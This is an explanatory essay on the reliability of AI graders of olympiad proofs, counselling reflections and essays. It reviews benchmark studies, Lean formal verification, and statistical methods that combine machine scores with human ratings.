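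2. The first fraction equals 1 − 1/(*a*+*b*+1), so it is at least 1 − 1/(3(*ab*)^(1/3)). Since *abc* = 1, this is 1 − *c*^(1/3)/3.
3. The other two fractions work the same way, so the whole sum is at least 3 − *S*/3, where *S* = *a*^(1/3) + *b*^(1/3) + *c*^(1/3).
4. By the rule about averages again, *S* ≥ 3.
5. Therefore the sum is at least 3 − 3/3 = 2.

The first four steps are correct. The fifth is wrong because the argument subtracts *S*, so if *S* is at least 3, then 3 − *S*/3 is at *most* 2. If *a* = 8, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1/8, then *S* is 3.5, and the argument shows only that the sum is at least 1.83. The actual sum is about 2.32.

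The conclusion is still true. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the cube roots of *a*, *b* and *c*. Since *x*³ + *y*³ ≥ *xy*(*x*+*y*) and *xyz* = 1, we get *a* + *b* + 1 ≥ *xy*(*x*+*y*+*z*), so 1/(*a*+*b*+1) ≤ *z*/(*x*+*y*+*z*). The three terms of this kind add up to at most 1, and the sum in the problem is 3 minus their total.

A grader that checks only whether the conclusion is true, or whether the proof uses suitable tools, would find nothing wrong with the flawed version. One inequality sign points the wrong way, in a line that reads like the others. This error invalidates the proof, and rewording can't fix it, because the bound in step 3 falls below 2 for most values.

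### The first comparisons

In early 2025, language models were very bad at grading proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of that year's USAMO, with four attempts at each problem, for a total of 264 solutions. Two experts marked each solution. Three models then marked the solutions using a marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample marking. One of them, o3-mini, gave its own solutions an average total of 19.5 out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. Another, o4-mini, came closer to the experts overall but still gave o1-pro's solutions 12.8 points, while the experts gave them 1.2.

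These graders are long out of date, and later ones improved quickly. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 people with olympiad experience labelled 5,062 machine-written proofs as correct or incorrect. When two of them read the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. On 292 test proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when its label was decided by a vote over five runs. Most of the test proofs were wrong, so a grader that rejected all of them would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

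Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the markers' own error rate from how often two of them agree. If each marker errs independently with probability *p*, two markers agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*². Setting this to the observed 0.904 gives *p* ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one marker had overlooked an error. When both markers overlook a subtle error, they count as agreeing, so the true rate may be higher.

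Marking proofs on a finer scale was harder. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 machine-written proofs marked by human experts. Models were given only the problem and the proof and had to label each proof correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The best of the five models tested, o3, chose the right label 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

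The same paper reports correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 with experts for a grader that also had a reference solution and grading guidelines. These can be high despite the 54% because they compare 14 models' average marks over 30 problems each. Errors on single proofs largely cancel in such averages, much as AutoMISC's wrong labels cancelled in its session totals. Luong and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend human checks on individual marks.

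### What a reference solution and marking scheme add

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of each aid separately. Five experts marked 435 proofs of 145 competition problems, and six models marked the same proofs, given different information each time. The table shows two of the models. "Error" is the average distance from the expert's mark, and "bias" is how far above or below the expert's mark the model was on average.

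| Information besides the proof | o3: error | o3: bias | DeepSeek-R1: error | DeepSeek-R1: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

The marking scheme helped more than the solution, probably because a solution shows what a complete answer looks like but not how many points an incomplete one deserves. Lacking a scheme inflated the scores of weak proofs most. With neither aid, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by about 1.7 points.

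Some of the benefit may come from matching these experts, who had used the same marking schemes. The model o3 became less accurate when the researchers replaced those schemes with new ones, even when the same model generated them from the same instructions.

A reference solution matters less when the grader only has to judge a proof right or wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight graders official solutions, and accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. The reason may be that a correct proof can take a different route from the one being graded. This is true of the flawed proof of the inequality, so comparing it with the correct proof does not reveal the error in step 5, and the grader still has to check that step itself.

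Ma and colleagues' best grader took the median of five marks that o3 gave with both aids. Its marks were too high about as often as they were too low. Its overly high marks resemble the mistakes of essay scorers, because it rewarded proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even if a central claim was false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps.

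### How often graders accept wrong proofs in 2026

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested newer models on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. The models received a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass, and by that standard the experts had failed 659 proofs and passed 341. The paper's precision and recall figures imply the counts below.

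| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 (28%) | 16 (5%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 (18%) | 38 (11%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 (10%) | 64 (19%) |
| Majority of the three | 107 (16%) | 30 (9%) |
| All three must accept | 45 (7%) | 76 (22%) |

These models are inexpensive, but paying more did not lower the false-positive rate. On a sample of 200 proofs, the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 accepted about 25 of 143 wrong proofs (17%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting accepted about 29 (20%).

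Many of these false positives are borderline. Of the 45 proofs that all three graders wrongly accepted, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. The graders could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a largely sound proof with a gap up or down. The other 13 had human marks of 3 or less, and accepting them is harder to excuse. GPT-5.5 re-marked 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier marks and agreed with the graders on ten.

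As with PAIR, precision would fall if good work were rarer. If one proof in twenty were correct and the error rates stayed the same, the three-model rule's precision would be about 37%.

Some graders do far worse on university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts marked more than 1,300 proofs of 272 problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the model Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts passed, the other 22.5% came from the 32.3% that they failed, so it accepted at least about 70% of the wrong proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated marks less, with averages up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

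*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models that graded without a reference solution on three sets of expert-marked proofs. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose two error rates therefore average about 12%. On two of the three sets, only proofs with a full score of 7 counted as correct, so some of the "wrong" proofs that models accepted had only trivial faults.

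The most direct test uses planted errors, which the counselling studies lacked. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems and inserted errors that should lose a chosen number of points. Two experts marked each of the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. On a weighted kappa, which counts a three-point disagreement nine times as heavily as a one-point disagreement, the experts reached 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 when given the solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Even with both aids and 16 votes, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro marked on average 1.4 points too high and Kimi K2.5 2.2 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 0.6 points too low.

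Forty-eight proofs of six problems are too few to rank models reliably. The test may also be unusually hard, because a planted error appears in an otherwise expert solution.

In late 2026, the best-tested graders agree with experts on about 85% to 90% of pass-or-fail decisions about olympiad proofs when given a reference solution. They accept roughly 7% to 20% of incorrect proofs. The models in Grayzel's test date from May 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones now exist, so the current rate of such errors may well be lower.

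### How capable graders miss errors

Naik and colleagues found that graders commonly make two mistakes. They repeat a proof's faulty reasoning and endorse it, or they work out a missing argument themselves and then mark the proof as if the writer had supplied it. Graders with greater mathematical ability could be more prone to the second mistake, since they can fill more gaps.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) also traced most of its own grader's errors to omissions in the proofs. A manual check of the grader's disagreements with GPT-5.4 found 13 mistakes by the grader, and in ten of them it had accepted a proof that lacked an important step.

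Prompts can make use of a model's habit of repairing flawed proofs. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts tells the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. With 12 such prompts, the fairly small GPT-OSS-120B found all but three of 140 known errors, but individual prompts rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. The researchers therefore wrote a second set of prompts and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 runs accepted it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the largest models they tested.

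Models also tend to grade their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, this was true of three of four models. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports more false positives when the same model wrote and checked a proof, even in separate sessions.

On research-level mathematics, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary prompted graders accepted text that looked rigorous but was mathematically empty. The paper's checker, which audits every step and every outside theorem, wrongly rejected three of 11 valid proofs, one because it applied a definition literally where the human expert had assumed the usual convention. The test included only 21 proofs in total.

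### Training on marked proofs

Most of these graders are prompted, but Dekoninck and colleagues also trained one, using reinforcement learning on 1,733 human-marked proofs to improve an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, close to that of much larger models. Both the training and test problems came almost entirely from school competitions. On 560 proofs from an undergraduate competition, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%, so much of what the model learned seems specific to one kind of problem.

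*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a similar approach, with a grader trained to list a proof's faults and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Such training can also degrade the grader's reasoning, much as a text generator deteriorates when it is trained to maximize a learned reward. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports repeated phrases and abrupt verdicts in the grader's output before training collapsed. The paper adds a second model that checks only whether the grader's explanations read normally. This is a sensible use of a style grader, because the first model still grades the mathematics.

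Human marks are expensive, so Ospanov and colleagues had a model plant errors in correct proofs and trained two smaller models on the results. Training raised the weighted kappa of the smaller of the two from 0.02 to 0.35 when it was given a solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it was not. This model seems to have learned to apply a marking scheme rather than to find errors unaided.

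### Checking a proof by computer

Formal checking can replace the grader's judgement of the argument. *Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called its *kernel* checks every step against fixed logical rules, so fluent wording has no effect on the result. The kernel would reject step 5 of the flawed proof because no valid rule turns *S* ≥ 3 into 3 − *S*/3 ≥ 2.

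If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions and Lean's basic axioms, unless the kernel has a fault. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes this as zero false positives, provided the translation into Lean has passed its own checks.

That condition matters because Lean checks only the statement it receives. Suppose a translator declares *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive whole numbers. Their product can then be 1 only if all three are 1, so the sum is exactly 2 and the problem becomes trivial. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this much weaker statement. If the translated assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them.

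*Magenta* (2026) leaves the comparison between the original problem and the formal statement to a learned judge, so it calls its result a "soft certificate". *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines three checks. One model compares the two statements directly, another translates the formal version back into ordinary language for comparison, and a program searches for a suspiciously easy proof. The risk of a persuasive error remains, but it is limited to the comparison of two short statements, which is easier than following pages of argument. In a competition, an expert could make that comparison once per problem instead of once per proof.

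Lean can confirm that a theorem is true by checking a correct proof of it, but this doesn't show whether a student's proof is correct. To grade the student's proof, a system has to translate each step into Lean, including the mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that tries to do this. It rarely accepted wrong or incomplete proofs, but its rate of false alarms was high for grading students. It marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

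Lean can also supply labels for training ordinary graders. *LeanPRM* (2026) used it to label the steps of 10,634 natural-language proofs without human markers. Claude Opus 5 then audited 30 steps labelled as mathematical errors and judged 13 of them sound. Most of these were correct steps whose formal version had failed for technical reasons. A grader trained on such labels could learn to reject correct steps.

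Counselling and essays have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. In a proof, fixed rules determine what follows from the stated assumptions, whereas a complex reflection deliberately goes beyond what follows from the client's words, and only the client can confirm it. An essay on public policy depends on evidence about the world and on how much weight each piece deserves. A program could check the essay's arithmetic or quotations, but no agreed rules turn those checks into a mark. Even in mathematics, Lean establishes only correctness, and a proof it accepts may still be too obscure for anyone to learn from.

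## Combining machine scores with human ratings

In counselling and essay writing, no program can settle whether a fluent text is true, so evaluators need people to judge that. People can't read every text, so someone has to choose which ones they read. Evaluators also have to decide what the readers should judge and how to combine their ratings with the machine's scores.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 responses to clients, and a grader that has mostly learned style accepts 800 of them. The numbers are invented.

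| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reflection | 345 | 5 | 350 |
| Fluent reflection that misreports the client | 455 | 0 | 455 |
| Advice or question | 0 | 195 | 195 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The grader's figure for the chatbot is 80%, but the true share of good responses is 35%.

### Dividing the work

Evaluators can use the grader to score style and have people judge only what it cannot, which is whether the response fits what the client said. Min and colleagues did something similar with VERVE, though they asked their raters about coherence, not accuracy. Evaluators can also split the human ratings between lay raters and experts.

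The style and accuracy results should not go into one average. A batch of false reflections that scores 0.9 for style and 0 for accuracy averages 0.45, and a developer who perfects the style can raise that to 0.5 without making any response true. If each response must instead pass on both style and accuracy, the batch scores 0.

Human raters can skip the responses that the grader rejected, but this saves little reading when the writer is fluent. In the example, they would still have to read 800 of the 1,000 responses, and they would never see the five sound reflections that the grader rejected.

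### Reading a random sample

Reading a random sample takes much less work. If people read 100 of the 800 accepted responses, they should find about 57 that misreport the client. That gives an estimate of about 43% for the grader's precision, give or take 10 percentage points, which is accurate enough to show that the 80% figure is badly wrong.

Detecting rare faults requires larger samples. If 3% of the accepted responses were false, a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A sample of 100 with no false responses is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 3% are false, but it does not show that none are.

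The sample has to be random, so evaluators cannot just take the first hundred responses of the day or the ones that users complained about. They may still sample some groups more heavily than others if they weight the results afterwards. Suppose 43% of accepted responses and 2.5% of rejected ones contain sound reflections. People who read 50 of each would find about 22 sound reflections in the first group and one in the second. The raw share of 23% is too low because rejected responses make up half the sample but only a fifth of the chatbot's output. Weighting each group by its share of the output gives 0.8 × 43% + 0.2 × 2.5%, or about 35%.

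### Reading selected cases

Many evaluators would rather have people check the cases where the grader seems most likely to be wrong, such as low scores or scores close to the cut-off. In the example, people who checked all 200 rejected responses would overturn five of them. The grader would appear to be right 97.5% of the time, but all 455 false reflections would remain.

Having people check only the uncertain scores fails for a similar reason. A style score near the cut-off means the text only partly resembles the grader's good examples. A reflection that misreports the client can resemble them as closely as an accurate one does, so it gets a high score and nobody reads it. Such *confident false positives* occur because the grader never learned to check whether a reflection matches what the client said, so its confidence doesn't measure that either.

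Disagreement between several graders is a better signal that a text needs expert review, but it misses the errors they share. In Grayzel's test of proof graders, all three models accepted 45 of the 659 wrong proofs, and a rule that sent only disputed proofs to an expert would have accepted them too. The discrepancy rule in essay testing also misses errors that the graders share.

Selection can also distort comparisons. One proposal is to let graders abstain when they are unsure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader abstains more often when a system is doing badly, the remaining scores overstate that system's performance.

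Selected checks are still useful for correcting low marks on good student answers, and they are an efficient way to find a known danger, such as a missed sign of suicide risk. But an evaluator cannot use them to estimate how often the grader is wrong overall, and so should also read a random sample of the high-scoring responses.

### Correcting the accepted share

Human ratings can also correct the grader's overall figure without anyone reading most of the texts. Let *T* be the true share of good texts. The *true-positive rate*, *t*, is the share of good texts that the grader accepts, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The accepted texts consist of good ones and bad ones:

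accepted share = *T* × *t* + (1 − *T*) × *f* = *f* + *T* × (*t* − *f*)

Solving for *T* gives

true share = (accepted share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

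PAIR's classroom results gave a true-positive rate of 0.986 and a false-positive rate of 0.316. If a grader with those rates accepts 80% of a chatbot's responses, the estimate is

(0.80 − 0.316) / (0.986 − 0.316) = 0.72.

But the classroom's bad responses were students' coursework, and this chatbot's bad responses are mostly fluent reflections with wrong content. In the example the grader accepts 455 of the 650 bad responses, a false-positive rate of 0.70. The estimate is then

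(0.80 − 0.70) / (0.986 − 0.70) = 0.35,

which is the true share. With the classroom rates, the formula would have removed only a small part of the error while making the result look properly corrected.

A grader's false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of bad text, so it changes with the mix. Here it is 100% for false reflections and zero for advice. If the developers stopped the chatbot from giving advice, every remaining bad response would be a false reflection, and the overall rate would rise to 100% with the same grader. The grader would then accept good and bad responses almost equally often, and no formula could recover the true share of good responses from its verdicts. People therefore have to measure the error rates on a random sample of the texts being graded, or on texts with the same mix of faults.

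Lee and colleagues show that the formula still holds when the share of good texts changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. They justify this condition by arguing that evaluators usually keep the same grader and instructions, but they acknowledge that a text's length or style may also affect the grader's verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the two error rates in a statistical model of the grader and lets them differ between groups of outputs. An evaluator could use such a method to give fluent and clumsy texts separate error rates, though people would still have to rate enough texts of each kind.

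The correction also magnifies mistakes in the error rates because it divides by *t* − *f*. At a false-positive rate of 0.70, a five-point mistake in that rate moves the estimate from 35% to either 21% or 45%. At the classroom rate of 0.316, the estimate is less sensitive to such mistakes, but the estimated true share still ranges from about 67% to 76% across the confidence interval for that rate.

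Without correction, the share of texts a grader accepts can be too high or too low, depending on how many texts are good. With PAIR's classroom rates, it is too high unless more than about 96% of the texts are good. In the classroom, 97.4% of responses were good and the grader accepted 96.9%, so the uncorrected share was nearly correct.

### When the correction is worth making

To measure a grader's error rates on a chatbot's responses, people must rate a random sample of those responses. Their ratings already give an estimate of the true share, so adding the grader's scores helps only if they make that estimate more precise.

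Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a grader must be for their formula to do better than averaging the human ratings alone. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad texts and can score as many texts as the evaluator likes, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the texts are good.

They tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for the formula to beat human ratings alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still gave more accurate win rates than the raw scores for all six chatbots tested, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18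 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

### Correcting an average

A second method makes better use of the same ratings, and it works for scores as well as for accept-or-reject verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe it for any machine prediction that is cheap but unreliable, with examples from astronomy to ecology. The evaluator takes the grader's average over all the texts and adds the average difference between human and machine scores on a random sample:

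estimate = machine average over all texts + average of (human − machine) over the sample.

Suppose a grader gives 10,000 responses an average score of 0.74, and people rate a random sample of 200. On that sample, the human average is 0.52 and the machine average is 0.72. People score the sample 0.20 lower than the grader does, so the estimated human average for all 10,000 responses is 0.74 − 0.20 = 0.54. This is slightly higher than 0.52 because the grader's scores suggest that the sampled responses were a little worse than the rest.

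The method is *unbiased*, which means that its estimates are right on average over repeated random samples, however bad the grader is. A bad grader only makes them less precise. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (human − machine) / *n* + variance of machine scores / *N*),

where *n* is the number of texts that people rated and *N* the number that only the grader scored. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the machine scores and the differences each have one of 0.30, the margin for the 10,000 responses is about 0.04. With the 200 human ratings alone it would be 0.06.

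Survey statisticians have used the same calculation for decades. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied a version of it, called *control variates*, to evaluating machine-written text. A control variate is a quantity that rises and falls with the one being estimated and whose true average is known. The grader can score every text, so its average score is known, and the evaluator can use that average to correct for a human-rated sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

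How strongly to correct depends on how good the grader is. With a weight λ, the estimate becomes

human average on the sample + λ × (machine average over all texts − machine average on the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. If there are so many unrated texts that the machine average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of human − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of machine) / *n*.

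This is smallest when λ equals the covariance divided by the variance of the machine scores. Putting that value back in gives

variance = (variance of human / *n*) × (1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between human and machine scores. Since the variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of ratings, *n* human ratings with the grader do the work of *n* / (1 − *r*²) without it. At a correlation of 0.78, which is PAIR's in the classroom, 100 ratings do the work of about 255. At 0.3 they do the work of only 110.

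The gain is smaller when there are few unrated texts. With *n* rated and *U* unrated texts, *r*² is multiplied by *U* / (*n* + *U*). For example, with 100 rated and 100 unrated texts, a correlation of 0.78 makes the 100 ratings worth about 144.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen formula for accept-or-reject verdicts. They proved that it gives the more precise estimate in large samples, and that with the best weight no other method can improve on it under the same assumptions. One of these assumptions is that the texts people rate are chosen at random.

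That condition matters when an evaluator reuses old ratings. In PAIR's classroom, the instructor's share of good responses was half a percentage point higher than the grader's. Adding that difference to a chatbot's accepted share of 80% gives 80.5%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the same classroom data, gives 72%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it can account for a new batch with fewer good texts. But for the fluent chatbot, both figures are far above the true 35% because the kind of bad text has changed too. Fresh ratings of the chatbot's own responses would correct the error in either method.

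The grader also must not be trained on the human-rated sample used to correct it. If it has memorised those ratings, its scores will differ less from human ratings on that sample than they do elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

Combining machine scores with human ratings in this way can correct the average but not individual scores. An evaluator may learn that the average should fall from 0.74 to 0.54 without learning which responses the grader overrated, so a student with an undeserved high score keeps it. Subtracting 0.20 from every score would not help a developer who uses the grader as a reward, because the false reflections would rank as high as before.

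### How much human work a grader can save

In practice, the reduction in human ratings needed has often been small. Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgements of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. Combining these judgements with the automatic measures of the time, most of which count words shared with a reference text, reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7% to 13%. They proved that no unbiased method could do better in general with the same measures and ratings.

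Current graders' scores correlate better with human ratings, but agreement poorly predicts how much human rating work a grader saves. The table shows the results of applying the formula to pass-or-fail counts from three studies described earlier, assuming an unlimited supply of similar unrated texts.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Correlation | What 100 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
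| PAIR on students' reflections | 98% | 0.62 | about 160 |
| GPT-4 on machine-written reflections | 91% | 0.46 | about 130 |
| Majority of three models on olympiad proofs | 86% | 0.72 | about 210 |

The proof graders agree with people least often but save the most work. Nearly all the reflections were good, so high agreement on them was easy to reach. The GPT-4 row is approximate because its counts are estimates. PAIR's correlation is lower here than the 0.78 above because this table reduces its scores to accept or reject.

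The case that matters most to AI developers is one where the tested system's answers are right at least as often as the grader's verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that *r*² cannot exceed one half in this case, so adding machine scores can at most double the effective number of human ratings.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the grader judges 900 of the answers correctly. The grader then makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. In the best case, it catches all 100 wrong answers and its only mistakes are rejections of right ones, so half of the 200 answers it rejects are right. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones is then 0.44, and combining its verdicts with 100 human ratings gives an estimate of the system's accuracy about as precise as 180 human ratings alone would give.

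Dorner and colleagues found the same thing on real benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, the gain from using GPT-4 as the grader stayed below a factor of two for all six systems. On a large multiple-choice test, the gain exceeded two only when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader report a probability instead of a yes or no increased the gain somewhat, but it stayed below two when the system under test was stronger than the grader.

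The limit does not apply where checking is easier than doing. The three proof graders were right about 86% of proofs, but only 34% of the proofs were correct, so their row in the table can exceed 200. Checking a reflection against a short transcript is probably also easier than writing a skilful one. A grader that checked reliably could save more than half of the human work, but a better style grader would not, because style is a poor guide to whether the chatbot's reflections are true.

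### Errors that differ between systems

Evaluators often want to know only which of two systems is better. The grader's ranking would still be right if it overrated both by the same amount. But it may overrate one more than the other, because systems make different kinds of mistakes and a developer may have trained one of them to score well with that grader.

Suppose system A has learned to write fluent false reflections, and the grader accepts 70% of its bad responses. System B's faults are more obvious, and the grader accepts 31.6% of its bad responses. If the grader accepts 85% of all A's responses and 80% of all B's, A appears to lead by five points. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with each system's own false-positive rate, puts the true shares of good responses at 52% for A and 72% for B.

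This can happen even when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can overrate one system by ten points and underrate another by ten. Without further knowledge, the ranking is safe only for systems that differ by more than 20 points. They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. A grader marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every system correctly answers all the questions that the grader answers correctly. The systems can then differ only on the questions the grader gets wrong. Each correct answer to those questions disagrees with the grader's and loses a point, so systems with more correct answers score lower.

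Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators measure a grader's error rates once and use them for two systems. The test used exam questions with known answers, so the true difference between the systems was known. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
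|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grader verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | −0.7 | +14.2 |

In biology, Gemma was actually ahead of Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it even further behind. The confidence intervals for both wrong estimates excluded zero, so a reader would not have seen from them that anything was wrong. The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divided by a small number, which magnified this mismatch.

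Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was still too high, and its interval of 9 to 20 points missed the true value of 4.8. Fiedler concludes that no correction can be trusted when the grader is this poor, and recommends that evaluators report both error rates for each system, with confidence intervals, and weaken their claims if the rates differ or the grader barely separates good answers from bad. Separate samples double the human work for two systems, but without them evaluators can't check whether sharing error rates is safe.

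Removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, takes less work than measuring each system's errors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps only if length is irrelevant to quality. On a set of questions with seven answers each, where the reference ranking also favoured detail, the grader found 52% of the top two answers after the effect of length was removed, down from 58%. GPT-4 produced the reference ranking, so the detail it favoured may not reflect quality either. Human ratings are needed to tell whether a long answer is padded or thorough.

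Comparing two systems takes fewer human ratings if people rate both systems' responses to the same inputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to the difference between the two systems' scores on each input. When there are many unrated inputs, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and machine *differences*. A correlation of 0.63 therefore saves about 40%.

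This can be much lower than the ordinary correlation. A grader and human raters may both give low scores wherever a client's statement is hard to answer, which raises the ordinary correlation but does not help anyone choose between two chatbots that face the same clients. On six sets of machine translations, Gao and colleagues found that rating both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than rating them on different ones. Their saving ratio also separated good automatic measures from poor ones more clearly than the usual correlations between systems' average scores.

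### Errors in the human ratings

All these methods treat the human ratings as the truth. If the ratings vary at random, the estimate stays unbiased, but the grader saves less work. Let γ be the variance of the raters' random error divided by the variance of true quality between texts, and let ρ be the grader's correlation with the average that an unlimited number of raters would give. Chaganty and colleagues show that each human rating is then worth

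(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

ratings without the grader. In their data, γ was about 1 for overall quality, so even a perfect grader could only double the value of a rating. Noise was as much of an obstacle as the weak automatic measures. In counselling it may be worse. The students who labelled reflections for the psychotherapy study had an individual reliability of about 0.38, and at that level a perfect grader would make 100 ratings worth about 160.

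Giving people a better task can reduce the noise. Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct a summary instead of rating it, and used the amount of editing as the score. This lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36, which raised the ceiling from 2 to about 3.8. But editing cost 40 cents per summary instead of 15, and it measures something slightly different from overall quality.

Collecting more ratings averages out random error but not errors that the raters have in common. Prediction-powered inference corrects the machine scores using the difference between them and the human ratings. As with essays, an error that people and the grader share cancels out of that difference, so it remains in the result. The method then gives a precise estimate of how these raters would score the text, including the effect of fluent wording on their scores.

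Readers in Park and colleagues' study missed about a third of invented details. If raters missed the same share of the chatbot's 455 false reflections, they would accept about 152 of them along with the 350 sound ones. The corrected figure would then be 50% instead of 35%, and a larger sample would narrow the interval without removing the error.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Chaganty and colleagues had people check those in a well-known question-answering dataset, and the checkers judged only 73.5% correct. The team inspected 30 of the rejected answers and found that about 95% were wrong.

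One remedy is to correct lay ratings the way evaluators correct the grader's scores. Lay raters rate a large sample, and experts with the full transcript and enough time rate a random part of it. Evaluators then use the average difference between the two sets of ratings to correct the lay result. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to lay ratings, so if lay raters are right less often than the system they judge, their ratings can at most double the value of the expert ratings.

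The evaluator can also plant known errors among the texts and count how many the raters catch. If they catch two thirds of the planted misreports and find 303 real ones, the true number is probably about 455. Raters also report errors that are not there, as 15.5% of Park and colleagues' readers did with sound explanations, so the evaluator must also include sound texts in the test and apply the full Rogan–Gladen formula to the raters. The planted errors must be about as hard to notice as the chatbot's own, which is difficult to arrange because nobody knows which errors every rater missed.
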